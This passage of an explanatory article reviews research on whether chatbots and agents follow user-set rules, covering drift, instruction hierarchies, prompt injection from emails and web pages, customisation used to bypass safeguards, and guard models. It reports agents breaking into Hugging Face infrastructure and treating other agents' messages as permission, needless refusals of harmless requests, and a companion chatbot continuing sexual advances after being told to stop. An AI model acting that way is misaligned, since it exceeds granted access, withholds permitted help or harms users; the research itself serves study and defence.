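The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so where it helped, the model must already have been able to find the preference but had not applied it. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for saved rules, because a model has more reason to act on an instruction like "Never recommend jazz" than on a remark like "I don't like jazz".

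Tests on newer models still find drift. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 rules that people had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested eleven models on them in simulated fifty-turn conversations. With a single rule, average accuracy fell by 26 per cent between the first reply and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12 per cent.

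Another model judged whether each reply followed the instruction. In a check on answers written to follow or break a rule, it wrongly rejected 11.5 per cent of those that followed the rule and wrongly accepted fewer than 1 per cent of those that broke it. The true accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than reported, but the judging errors alone don't explain why accuracy fell as the conversations went on.

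When the researchers replaced the rule partway through, accuracy returned to its starting level, then often fell faster than before. A new instruction evidently works well even late in a conversation.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found a similar decline in GPT-5 as they lengthened the conversation history from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same total length, GPT-5 did worse when more of the unrelated talk came after the preference. A one-sentence reminder helped about as much as more elaborate methods. In the longest histories, of about 247,000 tokens, searching for relevant old messages and showing them to the model again worked better.

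Drift therefore seems milder than it was in 2024, although the studies measured it differently. Users can counter it by repeating the rule next to an important request or by starting a new chat, which puts the saved instruction close to the request again.

### Many rules at once

Models have improved most clearly in how many simple rules they can follow in one reply. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68 per cent of the words when given all 500, and models tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones.

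In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words on lists of about 750 words and left out nearly half at 2,000.

In some of the remaining failures, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the whole task, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. In others, which involved the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

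A rule to include a particular word is easy to follow, because it rarely conflicts with other rules and the model has to obey it only once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva gave 14 models between one and twelve rules of different kinds and checked the answers with programs. With more than five or six rules, the models no longer performed reliably. Performance fell 2.4 times faster on rules about relationships within the text than on rules about individual words.

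The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A report that contains 4,950 of the 5,000 required words scores 99 per cent on Arize's test, but an answer passes Vasileva's only if it follows every rule.

Vasileva also found that breaking one rule hardly changed the chance of breaking another in the same answer, which supports estimating the chance of following every rule by multiplying the individual probabilities. If a model follows each rule 90 per cent of the time, it follows all of six rules 53 per cent of the time and all of twelve 28 per cent. But the success rate in the experiment levelled off at about 16 per cent, while multiplication would keep reducing it towards zero. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide for a short list of rules but too pessimistic for a very long one.

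Kutomanov (2026) made a finer measurement in *Instruction Capacity* by asking GPT-4o mini to replace words in a meaningless text according to a set of rules. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95 per cent of the replacements correct, and about half as many when the replacements were densest. GPT-4o mini is now old, so the number matters less than the method, which researchers could use to measure comparable limits for other models.

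Few people save more than a handful of rules, but chatbots can struggle to follow even three in a long conversation. When Canaverde and colleagues gave models three rules at the start, average accuracy fell by 38 per cent over fifty turns. When they introduced the rules one at a time, it fell by 63 per cent. Some of that larger fall is unavoidable, because the models began with one rule and ended with three, which are harder to follow. But once all three rules were in force, models did worse than if they had received them together. Users are therefore probably better off saving their rules in one place than adding them as they chat.

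PrefEval found an exception when a conversation contained several preferences. Models then followed each preference better, even if some conflicted. Zhao and colleagues suspect that each new preference draws the model's attention back to preferences in general.

### Rules that say "do not"

People often suspect that telling a chatbot not to mention something makes the chatbot more likely to mention it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer. Each prompt asked for a one-word answer but banned the obvious one, such as "Paris" for the capital of France.

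Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the banned word when the prompt didn't ban it. If that probability is *P*₀, the chance of breaking the rule was roughly

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

This comes to 5 per cent for a word the model would almost never have used, 17 per cent for one it would have used half the time, and 45 per cent for one it would almost always have used. The formula describes the average well, but results varied a lot between individual questions.

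Mentioning the banned word sometimes backfired, making the word more likely in 27 per cent of the failures, but also in 13 per cent of the successes. More often, when the ban failed, it had lowered the word's probability too little. Among the words the model was most inclined to use, the ban cut the probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked and 0.19 when it failed. The difference arose in the last few of the model's 28 layers, where some components pushed towards the usual answer more strongly than the instruction pushed away from it.

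This test was hard because the banned word was usually the correct answer and the model could reply with only one word. Ordinary writing offers more ways to avoid a word. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, avoided forbidden words 95 per cent of the time and included required words 98 per cent of the time. It always avoided commas when told to, but wrote a specified number of characters only 62 per cent of the time. Kutomanov also cites 2026 work in which prohibitions held up better than other rules when the model was also doing a demanding task.

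Negative rules can therefore work, and their success seems to depend more on the strength of the model's tendency to produce the forbidden output than on the words "do not". Where that tendency is strong, a user could try describing the alternative, such as "Refer to people by their job title" instead of "Don't write 'he' or 'she'", which leaves the model to find a substitute. Rana suggests avoiding the forbidden word in the instruction but did not test whether this helps.

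### Vague rules

A model given a rule such as "Be fair to everyone" has to work out when the rule applies and what it requires. It can get either wrong, and even when it tries to comply, the user may disagree with its interpretation.

Guo and colleagues tested how well models followed the same preferences expressed in four ways. A simulated user stated the preference directly, mentioned it during a longer conversation, hinted at it through a metaphor or complaint, or revealed it gradually by describing experiences. GPT-5 followed preferences less well as they became less explicit. Several weaker models did poorly with all four, so the wording made less difference to their results.

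Models also had trouble extending a preference to a new subject. Someone who prefers cruelty-free, environmentally friendly cosmetics may well want similar cleaning products, but the models were less likely to account for this than for a preference the user had stated. A reminder helped, but GPT-5 still did worse on these questions than on ones about the stated preferences, so it is safer for users to mention each subject they care about.

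Very vague rules are difficult even to test. Canaverde and colleagues dropped rules such as "Write a creative response" from their benchmark because the models judging the replies disagreed too often about whether a reply had complied. Their accuracy figures therefore apply only to fairly clear rules. Their filter would probably have kept "Use 'they' for anyone whose gender I haven't mentioned" but might have removed "Avoid gender stereotypes".

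### Habits from training

For a long time, ChatGPT users couldn't get a ban on em dashes to work, even though the instruction is short, clear and easy to check. Many people came to see the dash as a sign of AI writing, and users complained that ChatGPT kept producing it after they had forbidden it in their custom instructions. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would now obey such an instruction, and called this a "small-but-happy win". His post didn't give a success rate.

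Dashes are hard for a chatbot to avoid because a reply has so many places where one could go. Suppose a reply has twenty such places and the chatbot avoids a dash at each with probability 0.99. The reply will have no dashes only 82 per cent of the time, and fifty replies in a row without one are practically impossible.

But frequency can't be the full explanation, since GPT-4o obeyed the ban on commas, which are far more common than dashes. One possible reason is that a ban on commas is easy for a program to check, which makes it convenient for benchmarks and training. If so, developers had already trained models to obey that ban, but didn't train them to obey a ban on dashes until enough users complained.

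This problem can be more serious for agents, because the pressure to finish a task may outweigh a rule about how to do it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents in 194 tasks broke a workplace rule that came from either the user or an internal document. In the "persistence" condition, the set-up pushed the agent to keep working.

| Model | Rule from user | Rule from user, persistence | Rule in document | Rule in document, persistence |
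|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17.0% | 23.2% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.7% |

Persistence increased violations in every case, although only very slightly for Qwen when the rule came from the user. The gap between rules from a user and rules from a document is much larger for the Gemma models. Some of that gap may be intentional, since developers often train models to give a document less authority than a user. A saved instruction comes from the user but isn't part of the current request, so neither column matches it exactly.

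A chatbot's habits can also harm the person who set the limit. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) examined 800 reviews of Replika, an AI companion app, that described sexual harassment by the chatbot. They selected these from 35,105 negative reviews on the Google Play Store. Reviewers wrote that the chatbot made uninvited sexual advances and continued after they told it to stop. Some had wanted a friend or emotional support, and described feeling uncomfortable and violated.

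The 800 reviews are about 2 per cent of the negative ones, and people who write negative reviews aren't typical users, so the study can't show how common the problem was. Reviews also rarely include the full conversation, so the cause is usually unclear. The chatbot may have lost track of the request, returned to a romantic style it had learned in training, or behaved as the company intended. Some reviewers suspected that the advances were meant to sell paid subscriptions. If a company designed its chatbot to flirt, no wording of a user's rule would reliably stop it.

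These reviews also show the limits of an average success rate, because some failures matter more than others. Someone who dislikes dashes can put up with one failure in fifty replies, but someone who has asked a companion chatbot to stop making sexual advances shouldn't have to.

### Testing whether a rule does anything

When a chatbot gives good replies after a user adds a rule, it may have given them without the rule. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) presents a method for engineers to find out which rules in a system prompt help. In AIhub's *Interview with Anindya Das Antar* (2026), Das Antar compares the method to mixing paints to match a shade, where the paints are the rules and the shade is a set of answers that experts consider correct.

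In their main example, the expert answers came from professionals who had rated 4,870 CVs as high or low quality. The researchers wrote seven rules for GPT-4o and included each at random, which gave 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Asking about every CV under every combination would have taken 623,360 requests, so they trained a small neural network on 102,400 of GPT-4o's answers and used it to predict the rest.

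For each rule, the method estimates θ, the probability with which an engineer should switch the rule on. It starts from the assumption that θ is probably near 0.5, then favours values that bring the model's answers closer to the experts':

$$P(\text{expert answers} \mid \theta) \propto \frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{expert}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{model}})}$$

*D*ₖₗ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. An estimate well above 0.5 means the rule helps, one well below 0.5 means it hurts, and one close to 0.5 means it makes little difference. The table gives estimates from three comparisons.

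| Rule for judging CVs | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| Favour features that research links to high quality, such as fewer gaps in employment | 0.64 |
| Favour the opposite features (a deliberately bad rule) | 0.36 |
| Look for specific features, such as honours or volunteering | 0.58 |
| Consider general criteria, such as experience and skills | 0.54 |
| Ignore the applicant's name | 0.52 |
| Ignore the applicant's gender | 0.50 |
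| Ignore the applicant's ethnicity | 0.51 |

The method correctly rejected the bad rule, while the instructions to ignore names, gender and ethnicity had almost no measurable effect. GPT-4o may already have been ignoring these details or may have used them despite the instructions, and this test doesn't show which. An engineer could find out by swapping the names on the CVs, as Karvonen and Marks did.

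Rules can also interfere with each other. The specific and general criteria each scored above 0.5 when the researchers tested them as a pair, but fell to 0.36 and 0.37 in the test of all seven rules, probably because they overlapped with the research-based rule.

GPT-4o's F1 score rose modestly, from 0.65 without rules to 0.71 with the method's selection. F1 combines the share of highly rated CVs that deserved the rating with the share of deserving CVs that the model found. The estimates were very uncertain, with 94 per cent intervals running from below 0.1 to 1 for the last three rules in the table.

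The formula also has a weakness. Das Antar and colleagues define it as a comparison of the overall shares of high and low ratings, not of the ratings for each CV. Half the CVs were of high quality, so a model that rated a random half of them highly would match the experts perfectly at this step. The F1 score would show that many of these ratings were wrong, but only after the method had chosen its rules.

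An ordinary user can run a simple version of this test without the statistics. The user first finds requests where the chatbot does the unwanted thing without the rule, because a rule can't show any benefit on the others. The user then sends each request several times in new chats, with and without the rule, and compares the replies. If there are several rules, it helps to test each one alone and then all of them together. Repeating a few requests at the end of a long conversation will show whether the chatbot still follows the rules.

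Memory should be off during the test, so that earlier chats don't affect the replies. Replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence, as the Apple researchers did, can also help show whether any extra text has a similar effect.

Ten clean replies are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the chatbot will reliably follow the rule. A rule that failed 26 per cent of the time would still pass all ten independent tests about one time in twenty. The user would need about 150 clean replies to rule out a failure rate above 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

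## Who can override or remove a user's limit

The user, the developer and the provider can each override or remove a rule, even one that passes every test. When a chatbot reads web pages or email, text from a stranger can also compete with the rule.

### The user who wrote the rule

Users can delete a saved rule in a few seconds, and they can escape a rule they typed into a conversation if they open a new chat. A saved rule also applies in new chats, but users can ask for an exception, and a later request generally overrides an earlier one. The exception stays in the context, so the model may keep applying it for the rest of the conversation.

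How much it matters that users can delete their own rules depends on whom the rule restrains. "Don't guess anyone's gender" restrains the model, and the user doesn't want the model to break it, so being able to delete it does no harm. "Never give me calorie counts, even if I ask for them" restrains the user, who can also delete it.

Philosophers call it self-binding when people restrict their own later choices. The classic example is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged them to let him go. This worked because the crew disobeyed his later order. A chatbot that gives priority to the latest message would instead obey a user who asked it to remove a limit they had set earlier.

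A limit still helps against habit even if the user who set it can lift it at once. Someone who asks, without thinking, how many calories are in a pizza may stop when the chatbot mentions the rule. But the limit does little when the user has a strong craving, which is when they most wanted it to work.

### Study mode

ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, is a limit of this type. Students who turn it on get guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of a quick answer. The student chooses the limit, but OpenAI wrote the system instructions behind it with teachers, scientists and education experts, according to its *Introducing study mode* (2025). OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could change the instructions quickly.

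In ChatGPT's study mode, a student who asks for the answer is reminded that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). The student can also turn study mode off, which takes one press of the Backspace key on the current website. At launch, neither parents nor schools could prevent this, as OpenAI's Leah Belsky acknowledged in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*.

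OpenAI has since let other people impose study mode on a user. The table combines the rules from two OpenAI help pages, *Using study mode in ChatGPT* and *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Who turns it on | How the student can get out | Where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Turn it off at any time | Temporary chats, custom GPTs and projects |
| A parent with a linked account | Unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent | Existing chats, custom GPTs and projects |
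| An administrator at some universities | Ask the administrator | Custom GPTs and projects |

A university that requires study mode also removes the study mode button. OpenAI says only that a parent's setting controls how a teenager's new chats start, so it is unclear whether the teenager can turn study mode off during a chat. Any of these students can still open another company's chatbot.

A parent or university, not the student, sets the firmer limits, and the student has to accept them. OpenAI describes no equivalent for an adult who wants to stay in study mode until an exam.

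### Delays, locks and a second person's consent

A provider could offer adults a delay, so that deleting a rule takes effect only after, say, 24 hours. The delay would outlast most cravings and much late-night panic about homework, and the user would still have the final decision. It should apply only to loosening a rule, because users don't need protection from tightening one too quickly.

But a delay also stops people from quickly removing a bad rule. Someone who saved "Never discuss medication with me" may urgently need to know whether two drugs are safe together. The provider would have to allow exceptions for emergencies, and users could then claim an emergency to get round the rule.

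A lock prevents changes to a limit for a fixed period. OpenAI's "quiet hours", which a parent can set for a teenager, block ChatGPT completely at scheduled times. This block is dependable because no model has to interpret it, but it also stops harmless requests. A lock on "Never give me calorie counts" would be less intrusive, but the model could still misinterpret the rule or stop following it.

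Unlike a timer, a second person can tell a good reason for lifting a limit from an excuse. But the user has to trust that person, and may have to tell them about an eating disorder or a gambling problem. A controlling partner could also insist on being that person.

OpenAI's arrangement for families is less strict than requiring a parent's consent. Teenagers can leave at any time, though their parents are told, and parents can't read their conversations. Adults could use the same idea by naming a friend who is told when they remove a rule. This would leave them freer than needing the friend's permission, although they would still give up some privacy.

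All these remedies rely on people judging better when they set a limit than when they want to lift it. That is often the case with cravings, but people also learn and change their minds. A student who chose study mode in September may have good reason to want a quick answer by June. A lock is therefore easier to justify if the person it restrains chose it, knew how to end it and set an expiry date.

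### How a model learns whose instruction wins

A developer or provider can override a user's rule without removing it. Models learn this order of priority, called the instruction hierarchy, from training examples. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from outside sources.

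Some of the researchers' training examples contained compatible instructions. They took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts and put the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole request. Without such examples, a model might learn to ignore users altogether.

In other examples, the user's instruction conflicted with the system message, such as a request for legal advice when the system message forbade it. The researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't answer that way.

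They made an exception for narrow tools. A model whose only job is to summarise text, for example, should treat everything the user enters as text to summarise. If someone pasted in meeting minutes and added "Don't guess anyone's gender", a model trained this way might ignore the rule or include it in the summary.

The training made the model much harder to turn against its system message, but it also began to refuse some harmless requests.

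OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the resulting order as a process of elimination. Let *R*₀ be all possible replies and *A*ₖ the replies that the instructions at level *k* allow. Working down from the top level,

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k, \quad \text{or } R_{k-1} \text{ if the two have no reply in common}$$

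The guest whose hotel insists on Mr or Ms might write "Use no titles, and reply in French". No reply can satisfy both the hotel and the guest's whole message, so the formula, read literally, would also discard the request for French, although it conflicts with nothing. The researchers' description is more sensible, because under it the model ignores only the instructions that conflict.

Researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on simple rules that a short program could check, such as including the word "kiwi". Another model kept writing new messages to try to make GPT-5 Mini break those rules. The program rewarded replies that followed the higher-ranking rule, and some tasks penalised needless refusals.

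| Conflict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |

The figures are the shares of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction. The model's score for user preferences fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40. Success in these tests means the model more reliably overrides a user's instruction when it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, which is good for safety rules but worse for a guest who dislikes titles.

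### Whether models respect the order

In 2025, models often failed to put the system message's rules above the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,200 prompts in which the two gave incompatible rules. One might ask for at least ten sentences and the other for fewer than five. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system message's rule in only 10 to 46 per cent of replies on average, depending on the model.

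The models' own tendencies often decided which rule they followed. When neither rule had priority, all six still tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, and to write at least ten sentences rather than fewer than five. They differed on length in words, with Qwen tending strongly towards fewer than 50 and Llama-8B towards at least 300. The models also rarely mentioned the conflict, so a user whose rule was not followed would usually not have been told why. In the basic test, the share of replies that mentioned it ranged from 0.1 per cent for Qwen to 20 per cent for Llama-70B.

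Telling a model which rule takes priority may not help much. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier work that found little benefit. Geng and colleagues also got inconsistent results, but much better ones when they also labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2". When the user's message included both the labels and the order of priority, the models followed the higher-ranking rule 52 to 81 per cent of the time. Users whose own rules might conflict could try numbering them.

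Newer models vary widely in how often they follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 2,323 conflicts five times on each of 32 model configurations. In some conflicts, a user challenged a rule in the system message. In others, text from a tool, such as an email or a web page, included instructions to change what the model did for the user. The table shows the results for five of the models.

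| Model | System over user | User over outside text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best of these scores are far higher than those in *Control Illusion*, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The companies behind the strongest models have since released newer ones.

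On a set of direct conflicts, average compliance with the higher-ranking rule rose from 78 to 93 per cent when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A developer who words a rule this firmly can therefore expect it to override a user's preference more often.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that when the system's rule conflicted with the user's, some of its eight smaller models favoured the system's, some favoured the user's, and for others the position of the rule made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user. The researchers raised its compliance with the system's rule from 13 to 53 per cent by adjusting its internal signals. They showed this for only four conflicts, all about format, wording or style.

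### A different model behind the same chat

The provider can also change which model reads the user's rule. In 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicidal thoughts among young users, OpenAI began sending emotional requests to more restrictive models through what The Decoder calls a "safety router". Some people who preferred GPT-4o objected to the automatic switching, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*.

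OpenAI had a serious reason for the router, but the router can undo a user's work on an instruction. A user might adjust a rule such as "Don't reply to sadness with a list of tips" until GPT-4o follows it well. The router may then switch them to a different model on a bad day, when the rule matters most.

### Text from outsiders

An agent that handles someone's email has to read text that other people wrote, and it can mistake any instructions in that text for the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI lists it among the risks of agents in its 2025 rules and expects the model to deal with it mainly by respecting the order of authority.

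Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found on a web page. This strict approach is safe but sometimes inconvenient, because a user may want the model to follow a recipe or an installation guide. The user can then tell the model to follow that page.

In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models were worst at resisting outside text when it tried to change the format or wording of a reply. On average, they resisted in 50 per cent of those cases, compared with 80 per cent when it tried to make them disclose information. Many personal rules concern wording, so they may be among the easiest to override. This evidence is indirect, because the users in the tests gave ordinary tasks and had not saved any rules of their own.

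Developers can warn a model in the system message that text from tools is untrustworthy. A detailed warning raised average resistance from 63 to 76 per cent. Grok 4.20 improved from 31 to 89 per cent, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5 per cent, and no warning will make a model like Qwen safe to use unsupervised with an inbox. A user could save a similar warning, though the researchers didn't test one at the user level.

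Outside text can also come from other agents. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation, apparently looking for information that would help with their tasks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their system rules.

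The researchers argue that existing training sets lack conflicts between two whole tasks. In one of their examples, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should tag the user's request without carrying it out. Practising this teaches it to treat lower-ranking text as material to work on.

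They divided each model's performance with a conflict by its performance without one. After training on 9,544 such examples, this ratio rose by 34 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19 for Gemma4-12B. Both are small models, and the researchers did not test them against attackers who adapt to the new training. When they combined these examples with older ones, some ratios exceeded 100 per cent, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without. They regard this as a sign that it had become too defensive.

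### Using customisation to loosen the provider's limits

The text box where a user can forbid stereotypes also accepts text meant to bypass the provider's safety rules. If providers removed the box to prevent this, everyone else would lose it too. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) instead warn that people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access.

Training is the other main defence. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left attempts to escape the model's safety training out of their training examples, yet their model resisted them over 30 per cent better. In an experiment at OpenAI, Guo and colleagues gave their trained model a safety policy in its system message, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

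Harmful customisation can be hard to recognise when the user saves it. "Answer without disclaimers" suits a nurse who is tired of advice to see a doctor, but someone else could save the same words hoping to get dangerous instructions. The user's purpose may become clear only in a later request, so a provider that checks instructions only when users save them will block some harmless ones and let some harmful ones through.

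### Rules that users write for agents

A rule matters more when it decides what an agent may do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) describes "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and have their own computer. Users can give dots "Custom Rules" and decide what they may do alone. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In some workplaces, an administrator decides who may have one.

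Journalists already advise people to write such rules before they start. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell is happy for an agent to find a better deal on an internet bill, but considers letting it sign her up with a new provider very different.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require, including user-written rules, a way to interrupt the agent and a memory that users can edit. As they describe user-written rules, a user can say when the agent must ask for approval, and this overrides any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions.

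They want regulators involved because a developer could otherwise drop such a feature for convenience or under market pressure. But they recommend starting with the features that developers have least reason to offer. User-written rules would probably not come first, since they make agents more attractive.

Feng and colleagues see three difficulties with user-written rules. Agents have to apply rules that are vague or incomplete. An agent might also nudge the user towards approving the actions it proposes. And some rules will be malicious, such as those that disable the agent's built-in safeguards, so they call for someone to detect and remove these. They don't explain how to recognise a malicious rule. They examined the design of the systems but did not test how well any of them enforced a rule.

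Some rules would be easy to judge, such as one that tells the agent to ignore all its safety checks. The user may not have written that rule, since people copy instructions from each other and may not notice everything in a shared set, so removing it would protect the user. But "Pay bills under £50 without asking me" also removes a check, and it is a reasonable thing to want.

A provider that removes rules should at least tell the user which ones. If its software mistakenly deleted "Ask me before you spend money", a user who didn't know might stop checking what the agent was buying.

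## Checking a user's rules with a second model

A user who can't rely on a chatbot to follow a rule could have other software enforce it. This might be a guard model (a second model that checks requests or replies against a written policy) or a program that changes the chatbot's choice of words as it writes. Šekrst and colleagues proposed software of this kind but didn't test it. Other researchers have built and tested similar systems, but most enforce limits that the user didn't write.

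In principle, a guard model has an easier job than the chatbot. The chatbot has to write a good email while obeying the rule, but the guard model only has to judge whether the email breaks it. The guard model can also reread the rule for each reply, so its checks need not become less reliable as the conversation gets longer.

### Limits inferred from a user's past

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PSG-Agent*, describe a guardrail for AI agents that adapts to each user. They point out that the same advice can be safe for one person and harmful for another, such as a suggestion to take painkillers for someone on blood thinners. The user writes no rules, because the system infers them:

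1. The Profile Miner reads the user's past chats and current request. It fills in a profile that covers age, gender, occupation, health, personality and mood, with a confidence score for each entry.
2. The Input Guard compares the request with the profile and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. It then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses it and offers an alternative, or simply refuses. It also writes "personalized safety criteria", which list what the agent must and must not do for this user.
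3. The Plan Monitor checks the agent's plan against these criteria. It can restrict a tool or ask the agent for a new plan.
4. The Tool Firewall enforces the restrictions, for instance by allowing only one bank transfer a minute.
5. The Response Guard checks the draft reply and changes as little as it can, or refuses if it can't fix the problem.
6. The Memory Guardian decides whether to store the result for use in similar cases.

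In one of the researchers' examples, a 55-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, who seemed sad, asked the agent to order a large sugary cake. The Input Guard banned "high-sugar food recommendations" and changed her request to "Suggest a diabetic-friendly dessert for delivery." The agent replied that the cake wasn't the best option for her health. The system never asked whether the cake was for her, and she had never set a limit on sugar.

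Wu and colleagues tested PSG-Agent on about 2,900 requests, each paired with an invented user and labelled as one the agent should allow or refuse. They wrote 132 by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o. PSG-Agent, running on GPT-4o, matched the label 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.7 per cent for GPT-4o simply given the chat history. PSG-Agent caught 62 per cent of the requests it should have refused, while GPT-4o caught 25 per cent.

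Some of those labels are hard to defend. Under them, the agent should refuse to help a married man write to a former partner, and refuse to enrol an anxious 58-year-old widow in a data science course. It should also refuse to book a flu vaccination for a woman with a history of severe allergic reactions, although the clinic could check whether the vaccine was safe for her. Four AI safety researchers rated 86 per cent of a sample of 200 decisions as high quality, but nobody asked users whether they would want such a guardrail.

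The profiles also contained mistakes. The Profile Miner identified the user's occupation 99 per cent of the time and their health conditions 92 per cent, but their gender only 41 per cent. A guardrail that relied on the guessed gender could misgender the user.

*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, also infers limits, but enforces them one word at a time. It gives each user a weight for each of six categories: toxicity in general, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The weights are based on people's ratings of chatbot replies in an existing dataset, PRISM. If someone gave low ratings to replies that contained insults, their weight for insults went up.

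These people had not chosen their weights, and PRISM was designed mainly to study helpfulness. Someone may have given an insulting reply a low rating because it was wrong rather than insulting. Coroi also notes that a high weight can mean a user saw more toxic replies, not that they minded them more.

As Llama 3.1 8B writes a reply, it proposes its 20 most likely next tokens at each step. A small classifier called Detoxify estimates how toxic the text would become with each one. In the simplest version of the method, the software then adjusts the probability of each token *v*:

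$$\log P_{\text{guided}}(v) = \log P_{\text{base}}(v) - \alpha \sum_{c} w_c\,T_c(v)$$

*w*₍c₎ is the user's weight for category *c*, *T*₍c₎(*v*) is Detoxify's score, and α sets the steering strength. Coroi set α to 30,000 because the weights and scores are often tiny.

In an invented example with one category, a user's weight for insults is 0.02. The model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.5 and "unwise" 0.3, and Detoxify scores them 0.003 and 0.0005. The resulting penalties of 1.8 and 0.3 reduce 0.5 to about 0.08 and 0.3 to about 0.22, so the model writes "unwise".

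Coroi then checked whether the steering had reduced the kinds of toxicity that each user's weights emphasised. In 137 cases where the unsteered reply was noticeably toxic, the median cosine similarity between the weights and the reductions was 0.845. This is an angle of about 32 degrees, where 0 degrees would mean that the reductions followed the user's weights exactly.

The figure overstates how well the steering followed each user's preferences. Suppose a user's weights are 3 for insults and 1 for profanity, but the steering ignores them and reduces both by the same amount. The cosine similarity would still be 0.89. When Coroi compared the reductions with a random other user's weights, the median was 0.765. Only the gap of 0.08 reflects personalisation, and it is statistically significant but small. The mean similarity to users' own weights was also only 0.534, because about 20 users gave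 the most weight to categories that were almost absent from the unsteered reply.

The steering brought the toxicity of replies 15 to 21 per cent closer to that of replies the same users had accepted, depending on the version of the method. It hardly affected the model's general knowledge, but it could change the content of a reply as well as its tone. Asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model emphasised wars and conflicts, while the steered one emphasised compassion and tolerance. A user who had asked for fewer insults might not want that change. Coroi did not ask users to judge the results.

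### Fixed limits and adjustable ones

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, start from written policies instead of a profile. Their system, PACT, is a single model that classifies each request before answering it, so it does the checking without a second model. They made it by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B. It works through two policies in order:

1. It checks the request against a global policy that it learned in training. This covers 18 named risks, such as child sexual exploitation and chemical weapons, plus a category for risks that fit nowhere else.
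2. If it finds one of these risks, it redirects or refuses the request immediately and never consults the second policy.
3. Otherwise, it checks the request against a user policy in the system prompt, which lists further categories and an action for each.
4. It takes the action listed for that category, which can be to comply, to guide the user towards something constructive, or to reject the request.

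This resembles an instruction hierarchy, but each subject has its own action. For example, someone recovering from a gambling problem could set gambling to "guide", and a novelist could set horror to "comply".

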